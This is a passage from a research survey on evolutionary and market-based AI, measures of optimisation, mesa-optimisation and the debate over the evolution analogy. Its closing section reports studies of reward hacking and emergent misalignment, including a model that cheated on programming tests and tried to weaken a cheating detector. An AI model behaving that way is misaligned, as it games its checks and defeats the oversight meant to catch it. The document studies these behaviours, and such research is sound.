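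In another version, some agents wrote or modified other agents and received a share of their profits. Eurisko's rules for making rules were similar, but they earned a place in a list of discoverers instead of money. After a week, this version did 30 to 50 per cent better than a control that replaced the agents' creations with random mutations. But creating the new agents took so long that it did no better overall than ordinary Hayek.

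Hayek also learned to unscramble about half of a Rubik's cube. It then stopped improving because a market can reward a good agent only after mutation has produced one, and the next useful piece of code was too long for mutation to find.

Language models may help with that. *Economy of Minds* (2026) revives Baum's auctions with agents that share one language model but have different prompts. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports that a group of such agents raised its accuracy on mathematical problems from 15.9 to 57 per cent. The system also evolves its population of agents, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the auctions.

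### Webmind and Novamente

Hayek learned one type of puzzle at a time, whereas Ben Goertzel wanted a program with all the main abilities of a mind. In 1997 he and several friends founded the company that became Webmind Inc. At its largest, it had about 130 employees, 60 of them in Brazil.

*The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001) describes a network whose nodes stand for things such as concepts, texts and procedures, and whose links stand for relationships such as similarity. Many processes work on the same network. Some reason with uncertain logic or find loose associations, while others merge and split nodes to form new concepts. Goertzel expected intelligence to emerge from the interaction of these processes.

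One of these processes, evolution, was used to find new procedures. The program chose an important goal that it was achieving poorly, then built candidate procedures from components that had helped with similar goals. It selected the most effective candidates, recombined and mutated them, and used reasoning to estimate how well a candidate would work. Finding procedures this way took more computation than any other part of the design, and Goertzel planned to spread the work over thousands or even millions of computers.

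The design assigned credit to procedures that had been useful for important goals. A separate formula rated each node's importance, partly by its recent usefulness, and this rating determined how much processor time the node got.

At the start of 2001 the company completed version 0.5, the first to include all the modules. It was part of a system of more than 750,000 lines of code. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) admits that it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of interdependent settings, and experiments took too long for anyone to find good values for them. Many of the processes had never run together in interesting combinations or on realistic tasks.

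Goertzel had planned to teach the program like a child, through a chat window with buttons for reward and punishment, but this part did not work yet. The company did have products that sorted documents, searched text and predicted financial markets from the news. They used pieces of the AI code or lists of related words that the program had produced. Goertzel reports that the document sorter was 98 per cent accurate, compared with 40 to 60 per cent for rival products, but he gives no details of the test. Accuracy at sorting documents would in any case be weak evidence of general intelligence.

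Webmind closed on 2 April 2001 because it ran out of money. The technology market had collapsed, an overseas media company had withdrawn a promised investment after eight months of negotiation, and part of a replacement deal had fallen through. Webmind Inc. said in a press release that the AI had been due for completion in mid-2002, but the technical problems alone make that date look very optimistic. The company closed before anyone could test whether the processes would produce intelligence together.

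Goertzel and some of his colleagues started again with a more efficient system called Novamente. It combined probabilistic reasoning with a new method of evolving programs, and used an artificial economy to assign credit and attention. In the version that Ikle, Pitt and colleagues describe in *Economic Attention Networks*, every item in the network has two balances. Short-term importance buys processor time and long-term importance buys a place in memory. Items earn importance by being useful and pay rent to keep their places.

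The method for evolving programs was MOSES, short for meta-optimizing semantic evolutionary search, which Moshe Looks developed for his doctorate. Looks (2006), in *Competent Program Evolution*, argues that a program can build a good representation for each problem automatically, work that people had usually done by hand. MOSES repeats four steps:

1. It takes a promising program and simplifies it to a standard form. For example, "x and (x or y)" becomes "x", because the two always give the same answer.
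2. It finds places where a small change would alter what the program does, and treats each as a knob with a few settings.
3. It searches for good combinations of settings.
4. It simplifies the best new programs and starts again from them.

Simplification removes the useless code that causes bloat and keeps the search from testing many versions of the same program. The knobs serve the same purpose as Lenat's slots, but MOSES creates them automatically.

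Looks's experiments showed that MOSES worked on both test cases and practical problems, and MOSES outlasted Novamente, the system it was meant for. *About MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search)*, a page on the forum of Goertzel's later Hyperon project, offers the code and invites contributions. Novamente's builders never completed its full design, and their best-known demonstration was a group of virtual animals that learned tricks from a human teacher.

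### Yudkowsky's design for a seed AI

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, published plans for a seed AI, an AI designed to improve its own design repeatedly from a modest start. The fullest account of how such a mind might work is Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a chapter for Goertzel and Pennachin's book on AGI. It divides a mind into five levels, each built from the one below:

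- **Code** is the program itself, which corresponds roughly to the circuits of the brain.
- **Sensory modalities** are systems for handling a type of perception, such as sight. An AI might have one for perceiving computer code.
- **Concepts** are patterns learned from experience, such as "triangular" and "light bulb".
- **Thoughts** combine concepts, so that someone can picture a triangular light bulb without having seen one.
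- **Deliberation** is a series of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

Yudkowsky took much of the argument from the evolutionary psychology of John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. If an eye needed five genes, and each were present independently in 20 per cent of a population, only one individual in 3,125 would have a complete eye, so selection could hardly favour any of the genes for helping to build one. Evolution therefore has to add parts one at a time, each useful as soon as it appears, and complex organs end up nearly identical throughout a species. Yudkowsky concluded that AI researchers should study the machinery that all people share and pay much less attention to what makes one person cleverer than another.

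This also led him to reject the search for a single principle of intelligence, such as logic or parallel processing. He called this search "physics envy" and thought it explained why researchers had treated Eurisko as a failed theory when they could have reused its methods. Language models are evidence against the strong form of his view because their networks are fairly uniform, although training may have created specialised parts inside them.

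Yudkowsky called evolution "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template". Our ancestors had complex brains long before they had general intelligence, because evolution cannot prepare parts for a future purpose. Human designers can plan ahead and change several parts at once. He therefore expected a successful project to start with a complete but very limited mind, then use that mind's intelligence to help build the rest. Programmers would make most of the improvements at first, and the AI would take over more as it came to understand its own code.

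The paper describes an AI design that the Institute never built, so no experiment tested whether the five levels would work together or whether each improvement would make the next one easier. Yudkowsky later rejected his design.

### Which part deserves the credit?

| Project | What earned credit | How the project set the amount | How far anyone tested it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier systems | Rules that triggered a paying rule or were active at a reward | Equal shares of bids and rewards | Worked on short chains |
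| Hayek | The agent that owned the world | The next winning bid, plus any reward | Worked on chains of hundreds of agents |
| Webmind and Novamente | Procedures and concepts that helped with current goals | Formulas that programmers wrote and tuned | Only parts of the systems |
| Yudkowsky's seed AI | Parts whose purpose the AI understood | Reasoning about the design | Never built |

Only Hayek's method succeeded in a demanding test, but it depends on parts that can take turns. In an auction, the change in the price of the world after an agent acts shows roughly how much the agent contributed. Webmind's processes all worked on the same network at once, so there was no point between actions at which to set a price, and the programmers had to decide what counted as useful. A market for a whole mind would probably also require agents to buy and sell information among themselves, and Baum and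 Durdanovic had not worked out how they could do this.

Yudkowsky's comparison of a mind with a body shows how hard the general problem is. If someone's heart or lungs stop, the whole body stops working, so judging each organ by what happens without it would give each of them all the credit. An engineer who knows that the heart pumps blood and the lungs supply it with oxygen does not need to divide the credit, and can see which one to repair when something goes wrong. Turing had relied on the same ability when he expected an experimenter to trace the causes of a machine's weaknesses. A seed AI would need this ability early on, when it might understand very little of its own design.

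## Are intelligence and evolution two cases of one process?

When Yudkowsky wrote "Levels of Organization", he thought of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. Selection was blind and had to try everything out in reality, while intelligence could look ahead and test ideas in the imagination. He dates the collapse of his early views on AI to when he saw both as examples of an optimisation process. *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes how his view changed.

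After Yudkowsky put a draft of the paper online, a reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether he was following the human mind too closely. Yudkowsky had said that he did not want to copy it, but the only levels of organisation he proposed for the AI were those he had described in human thinking. He replied that a completely alien design would be too difficult, because engineers could not understand such a mind while building it. By 2008 he considered this an excuse. He wrote that people who understand how something works can usually build it in many shapes, and that only those who do not understand flight think a flying machine needs feathers.

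He changed his mind while trying to write a science-fiction story about a physical effect that forced a certain event to happen in the future. If C had to happen, then so did B, which led to C, and A, which led to B. The effect had no mind and no population of competing variants, yet it could bring about outcomes as unlikely as those that planners and natural selection produce. Before, he had simply contrasted intelligence with evolution, but this third example made him look for what they had in common, and he saw that all three confined the future to a small part of what was possible.

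This also changed how Yudkowsky thought about goals. He concluded that an optimiser could steer towards any outcome, depending on how it ranked outcomes. People tend to imagine a machine with a goal as something like a person, who might notice that the goal is foolish or is not what the programmers meant, but nobody expects a physical effect to notice such things. He then saw that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity by turning everything within reach into general-purpose tools that nobody would use.

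Yudkowsky wrote this account from memory about six years after the paper. He warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even the years, and that people who were there had already corrected him once. One commenter remembered much of the change happening about a year earlier. The post is therefore better evidence of what he came to believe than of exactly when or why.

Others had also tried to explain thought and evolution as one process. Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argued that when a system fits some criterion, the best explanation is generally some form of variation and selection, and that thinking is therefore also a kind of selection. Yudkowsky's idea is broader because it describes only the result, so it also covers the effect in his story, which involves neither variation nor selection.

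### Counting the bits

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) turns the idea into a number. Rank all the possible outcomes, count those at least as good as the one that occurred, and divide by the total. The amount of optimisation in bits is

−log₂(outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes).

Each extra bit halves the share, so 20 bits means a share of about one in a million. For infinitely many outcomes, or outcomes that are not equally likely, the share becomes the probability of doing at least as well without any optimisation.

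If more ones are better, for example, seven of the 64 six-digit binary strings from the start of this report are at least as good as 110111: the six with five ones, and 111111. A process that ends at 110111 has therefore achieved −log₂(7/64), or about 3.2, bits of optimisation.

| Final string | Ranking | Baseline | Share at least as good | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110111 | More ones are better | All strings equally likely | 7 in 64 | 3.2 |
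| 111111 | More ones are better | All strings equally likely | 1 in 64 | 6 |
| 111111 | 000000 is best, otherwise more ones are better | All strings equally likely | 2 in 64 | 5 |
| 111111 | More zeros are better | All strings equally likely | 64 in 64 | 0 |
| 111111 | More ones are better | Each digit is a 1 with 90% probability | 53% | 0.9 |

The string 111111 can score anything from 0 to 6 bits, depending on the ranking and the baseline. It is reasonable to have to specify the ranking, since nobody can say how well a process has done without saying at what. The baseline is more awkward, because changing it can give the same car a very different score. Yudkowsky compares a car with a random jumble of its parts, which gives the car an enormous score. Compared with the cars a factory normally produces, an average car scores one bit, because half of them are at least as good.

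Readers of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, argued about this at length. One pointed out that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, yet a baseline that treats every arrangement of matter as equally likely gives the taco the same score in both places. A sensible score requires specifying how likely a taco would be in each place if nobody were trying to get one, and the reader thought that this was nearly the whole problem.

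The formula also doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another. If three outcomes have values of 100, 99 and 0, the second best scores 0.58 bits, the same as if the values were 100, 1 and 0. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* considers a version that uses the values as well as the order. But that version's result depends on the value of the worst outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening, and the review doesn't find a satisfactory replacement.

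The formula also leaves out effort. A hill climber that needs a dozen flips to reach 111111 and a program that has to try half of all the strings both score 6 bits. The measure describes an outcome, whereas MacKay's bits per generation are a rate. One early reader complained that it reflected the size of the problem more than the quality of the optimiser. The economist Robin Hanson added that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as *efficient* optimisation across many fields, rather than as the number of bits in a single field. This definition takes the effort of the search into account but gives no formula for it.

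### Real trials and imagined ones

Intelligence and evolution share a measure, but that does not make them alike, and Yudkowsky complained that it drove him "up the wall" when people called both evolutionary. Natural selection tries a variant by letting it live or die. It has no foresight and takes hundreds of generations to do much. A planner can imagine a design, reject it and imagine another without building either. Yudkowsky notes in *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion* that a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

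The planner gains this speed by relying on a model of the world, which can be wrong. *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* compares two ways of searching a pile of rocks by weight. Someone who compares the rocks directly on a balance relies only on the balance. Someone who weighs each rock once and then searches a spreadsheet of the weights can also go wrong if the scale drifts, the measurements are too rough, the file is corrupted or the chosen row is matched to the wrong rock.

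Simulated evolution falls between intelligence and natural evolution. Thompson's circuit evolved on a real chip, so selection could use physical effects that he had not thought of. Sims's creatures evolved in a model, and the search exploited errors in the model or the score. Simulated evolution therefore lacks foresight, as natural evolution does, and doesn't test designs in the real world, although each trial takes far fewer resources.

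In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski argues that the word "optimisation" covers two quite different activities. In *selection*, a process can produce any candidate, evaluate it and try again, and only the final choice matters. In *control*, there is only one attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile follows a single path, and every turn affects which turns remain possible.

The measure in bits suits selection much better than it suits a guided missile. A genetic algorithm has a list of possible strings and an explicit score, so anyone can compare its answer with a random string. The missile takes only one path. To calculate its bits, someone has to decide which paths were possible, how likely each would have been without guidance, and perhaps what its target is.

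Selection and control often occur together. A chess program is a controller because it has to play one game in which each move counts, but it uses selection to choose its moves, examining millions of positions. Selection can also involve control. When each test takes a lot of time or computation, a good search program has to choose its next test carefully. Lenat's Eurisko selected a fleet through months of simulated battles, but in the tournament the fleet fought each battle only once.

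Natural selection is hard to classify as either selection or control. Demski counts it as selection because it tries many variants and keeps some. But these trials have real consequences, since the species has to survive on the variants in the meantime. Demski considered several more precise ways to distinguish selection from control, found counterexamples to each, and thought the two might be ways of analysing a system rather than kinds of system.

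### Returning to the target

*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) uses robustness instead of improbability as the test for optimisation. An *optimising system* is one that tends to move from a wide range of starting points to a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way.

Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It repeatedly adjusts an estimate x to reduce (x² − 2)², moving it by a thousandth of the slope each time. Starting from 1, the next estimate is 1.004, and the estimate gradually approaches 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 during the run, the next one is 2.916, and the estimate gradually returns to 1.414. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such interference. The program does not recover from every number, although Flint writes that it does. From −1 it goes to −1.414, and at 0 the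 slope is zero, so it stays there. The example still fits the definition, which allows a limited range of starting points.

Builders and the house they are working on also form an optimising system, because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A tree is one too, because it can regrow from its stump. Bouncing billiard balls do not qualify, since moving one changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap does not qualify either, because it does nothing to bring back a drop of water that gets out. It is a problem case for Yudkowsky's measure because water confined to a bottle is a very unlikely arrangement of water.

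*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses a narrower definition, in which an optimiser must search internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The table applies all three tests to the same cases, ranking the outcomes in the obvious way for each case.

| Case | Reaches an unlikely outcome | Recovers from disturbance | Searches internally |
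|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Yes | No | No |
| Ball rolling into a valley | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tree | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Natural selection | Yes | Within limits | It tries variants, but nothing in it represents an objective |

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, though a weak case. Adding a robot programmed to get the ball to the bottom makes the system more robust, because the robot can lift the ball over a barrier, but it also makes the target easy to change. Altering a few of the robot's memory cells could make it carry the ball to the top of the hill, whereas no such small change would make the ball roll uphill by itself.

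That ability to take on a new target is one of the more useful differences between the systems in this report. A programmer can give a genetic algorithm a new scoring function in a minute, but changing what a wild species is selected for requires changing the conditions in which it lives.

Robustness is also hard to test in a program that finds the lowest point of a curve by solving an equation. Such a program plainly optimises, but it has no running estimate to disturb. The general concept of optimisation is still unsettled, and *Defining optimization*, a research group's description of its work, lists finding an exact definition among its core problems.

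### Does everything optimise something?

Some of the first objections came from readers of Yudkowsky's posts. A commenter named Roko denied that his mind was an optimisation process, arguing that people do not have one fixed ranking of outcomes. Someone might prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. No ranking fits those preferences, so nobody can count the outcomes "at least as good" as coffee.

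Yudkowsky agreed that people do not consistently maximise anything, and wrote that evolution doesn't either. He called the general idea an approximation that describes the kind of work being done. That is a fair answer when comparing a car with a heap of parts, because almost any human ranking puts the car higher, but it is less useful for predicting an advanced AI. Roko also objected that he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds end up with a fixed ranking, and Yudkowsky's reply about approximation contains none.

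Another objection is that the idea excludes nothing, because any behaviour maximises some function. Roko suggested that a program that outputs A, then B, then A again for ever maximises no function. Another reader supplied a function that it does maximise, which gives 1 to a history in which A and B alternate and 0 to every other history. Roko answered that he had meant functions of the state of the world at one moment. But there is no strong reason to exclude functions of whole histories, since some things people value, such as pleasure, take time. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point with a bottle cap, which perfectly maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

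For Yudkowsky, describing a process in terms of a goal is useful when it shortens the account of what happens. Suppose thirty coin flips produce a random-looking sequence, which takes 30 bits to write down. Saying that a mind wanted exactly that sequence saves nothing, because stating what the mind wanted means writing down the same sequence. If the coin always lands heads, "always heads" is already short without mentioning a mind. But a taxi passenger often cannot predict the next turn and can still predict the destination. The driver's goal takes a few words to state, replaces a long list of turns, and still applies when a road is closed.

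This is a good reply, but it makes optimisation depend partly on what the observer knows. Someone who could calculate every movement in the driver's brain would not need the goal.

Even where the description is useful, the definition alone predicts little. Knowing that natural selection is an optimisation process isn't enough to work out how fast it goes, where it gets stuck or what it will produce. These depend on the variation, the representation and the objective, which is why the earlier experiments needed so much detail. The no-free-lunch theorem supports this.

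Yudkowsky used the general idea to make one large prediction. Natural selection has rarely altered its own workings, though sexual reproduction is an exception. Humans have invented science without redesigning their brains. In both cases the products improve while the process that makes them stays nearly the same. An AI that rewrote itself would change the process too, so he expected its progress to look completely different from anything in Earth's history. He answered the objection that each improvement might take exponentially more work than the last by arguing that natural selection had produced humans without needing exponentially more time for each step.

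The reply is weak, because the rate at which selection improved brains is poor evidence of how hard it is for a brain to improve itself. Eurisko could rewrite its own rules and still stalled, and self-improvement accounted for less than half of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gain. Yudkowsky himself described the argument as reasoning by analogy, which he considered good for qualitative predictions at best.

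### Why selection did not make people want descendants

Once we distinguish the process from its product, we can ask whether they have the same objective. Natural selection has favoured genes that led to more surviving offspring for their carriers or their carriers' close relatives. Yet people use contraception, and some decide to have no children.

Selection could favour a desire only through its effects. An ancestor who enjoyed food and sex and loved the resulting children left more descendants than one who did not. Acting on these desires produced offspring even though, for most of human history, nobody understood genes. Reliable contraception later let people have sex without having children, and they went on pursuing what they enjoyed. Although people now understand natural selection well enough to aim at leaving as many descendants as possible, hardly any want to.

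Hubinger and colleagues gave this pattern its usual vocabulary. In training a neural network, a *base optimiser* such as gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its score. If the resulting network itself searches for good actions, they call it a *mesa-optimiser*. The *base objective* is the score that guided the training, and the *mesa-objective* is whatever the network uses to choose between actions. They took "mesa" from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta", and the term is unrelated to Minsky's mesa phenomenon, the plateau.

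They illustrate the danger with a program that learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score, and training cannot distinguish the two objectives. If the program later meets blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects. Lauro Langosco and colleagues found something similar in 2022, when they trained a program on a video game in which the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level.

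In the earlier experiments with exploited measures, the score was wrong, and Sims's falling creatures did exactly what it rewarded. In the maze, the program could learn something else even if the score was right. A developer may therefore have to solve two problems, which Hubinger and colleagues call *outer alignment* (getting the score right) and *inner alignment* (making the network's objective match the score).

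In a footnote, they called evolution "an evocative analogy" and partly an existence proof, and did not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They also stressed that a network need not be an optimiser of any kind. A program can label images very well without searching for anything, just as most organisms follow inherited habits without planning.

### The dispute over the analogy

The physicist and AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argued that people would probably not build AGI in the way that evolution built the brain. He broke the analogy into three claims:

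- An outer process searches automatically for an inner program.
- The outer process does most of the design, so people do not understand how the inner program works.
- The inner program is intelligent by itself. A person who meets a hard question does not need to wait for a few generations of descendants to answer it.

Byrnes expected one of the last two to fail. Automated search is the best way to make programs that run quickly but are very complicated, such as one that recognises trucks. A learning algorithm, by contrast, rests on a few simple principles and can take weeks to run. He pointed out that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm themselves, much as engineers had studied flapping wings without breeding generations of flying machines.

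He therefore preferred to compare the human genome with a programmer's code, and a lifetime of learning with the training of a network. In this comparison, engineers take the place of evolution, and an adult's habits and knowledge correspond to the trained network.

His historical claim has since weakened. In October 2025 Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a learning rule that a computer had discovered by training many generations of agents. On a standard set of 57 Atari games, it beat the rules that people had designed. People still chose the framework for the search, so this falls short of evolving a brain. Language models also complicate his claim. People designed the training procedure, but the network's methods of reasoning developed during training, and researchers understand only parts of them.

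Rejecting the analogy did not make Byrnes an optimist. He expected very difficult problems of inner alignment whichever way people built AGI.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Quintin Pope, 2023) went further. The "sharp left turn" is a prediction by Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, that an AI's abilities will suddenly extend to many new fields but its good behaviour will not. Soares mainly compares this to humans, who went from stone tools to moon landings in very little evolutionary time and developed contraception, although evolution had selected them for reproduction.

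Pope attributes that leap to culture. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly everything it has learned disappears when it dies. Once people could pass on knowledge through culture, some of this learning began to accumulate. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes more than 1.2 billion in a generation of twenty years, while natural selection makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than the genes. This figure depends heavily on Pope's guesses and on treating one update in a brain as equal to one generation of selection, but culture is clearly much faster.

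AI developers spend most of their computation on training the model itself, rather than running billions of learning steps and deleting the result to make one small change to the design. Pope concluded that they could not gain nearly as much as evolution did by keeping learning that was previously discarded, so evolution gives no reason to expect a comparable leap in AI. He still thought rapid progress was possible if AI took over AI research, but that evidence about this should come from AI rather than from evolution.

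He also rejected the lesson usually drawn from contraception. In the maze example, one trained program moves from red doors to blue ones. But the brain of a person born today learned from the modern world from the start, rather than growing up on the savannah and then moving to a city. People then and now are therefore more like two separate training runs than one program in two environments.

Whether this answers the argument depends on what one thinks evolution trained. If it trained an adult's desires, Pope is right that each generation is a new run. If it trained the genome, the same genome that once led to many children now leads to few, and the environment has changed, as in the maze. A trained network's weights resemble the genome in that training on the score shaped them directly, and resemble the adult in that they already contain detailed knowledge. The comparison with the maze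 still holds, but more loosely than the simple story suggests.

Pope also argues that "whitebox" optimisation controls its product better than "blackbox" optimisation, even when the person using it does not understand the product. Gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the score and adjusts all the weights accordingly, whereas natural selection depends only on which organisms leave offspring. Developers can also examine a model during training, change the data and start again. These differences are a good reason to expect closer control than evolution had. But if two objectives score equally well on every training example, the calculation gives no reason to prefer either.

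*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (Byrnes, 2025) quotes Yudkowsky's own case for worrying, which rests partly on that gap. He argues that training corrects a false belief because it leads to wrong predictions, but that nothing corrects an unwanted objective that agrees with the score during training, because it causes no errors. This argument does not rely on facts about natural selection.

Pope's account of culture has critics too. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls it misleading about evolutionary history, including its claim about how other animals pass on information. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn to use tools by watching their mothers. Byrnes thinks passing on ideas is only part of what made human knowledge grow, because people also have to judge which ideas make sense and build on those. He says mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens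 and paper would come out knowing more mathematics without having received any new data.

On this view, a leap could come when AI systems can produce ideas, judge them and accumulate the good ones. Byrnes thought in January 2025 that publicly available models could not yet do this to any significant degree. Systems that keep an archive of tested programs, such as AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, have since done it wherever a computer can check the result. Byrnes agrees with Pope that human evolution is not a great analogy, but still sees some reason to worry about a sudden leap.

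### What trained models add

Experiments on trained networks can test parts of this directly. Thomas Bush and colleagues reported in 2025 on a network that had learned, without a built-in planner, to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get one stuck. They found that the network's internal activity represented, square by square, where it would move and push the boxes. When they altered that activity, the network followed the altered route. Its plans also improved when it had extra time to compute before moving. This is good evidence that training can produce a program that searches, as Hubinger and colleagues had suggested, but it doesn't show that training produced a wrong objective, since the network's plans were aimed at solving the puzzle.

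In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on others. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws and did not mention them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as praising the idea of AI ruling over people, to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code. The version published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50 per cent in some models. The hostile answers did not appear when the researchers trained the model on the same flawed code but had the user request it for a security class.

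The researchers had chosen that code because it was bad, so the result might not apply to ordinary training. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment closer to ordinary training. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's own training, where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to do things that the training had never rewarded. When asked to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to weaken the program in 12 per cent of trials.

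The team then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated as much as before, but most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

These results support the claim that a trained system can pick up aims or habits that are not part of the score it is trained on. They do not show that the models searched for ways to satisfy a fixed internal objective, since a model that has learned to imitate an untrustworthy character might behave the same way. Evolution is also a poor guide to the cause. In both experiments, identical or nearly identical behaviour had different effects depending on the words that accompanied it, because the models had already learned from human writing what those words implied. Words gave the developers a way to influence the models besides reward, as Turing had wanted for his child machine.
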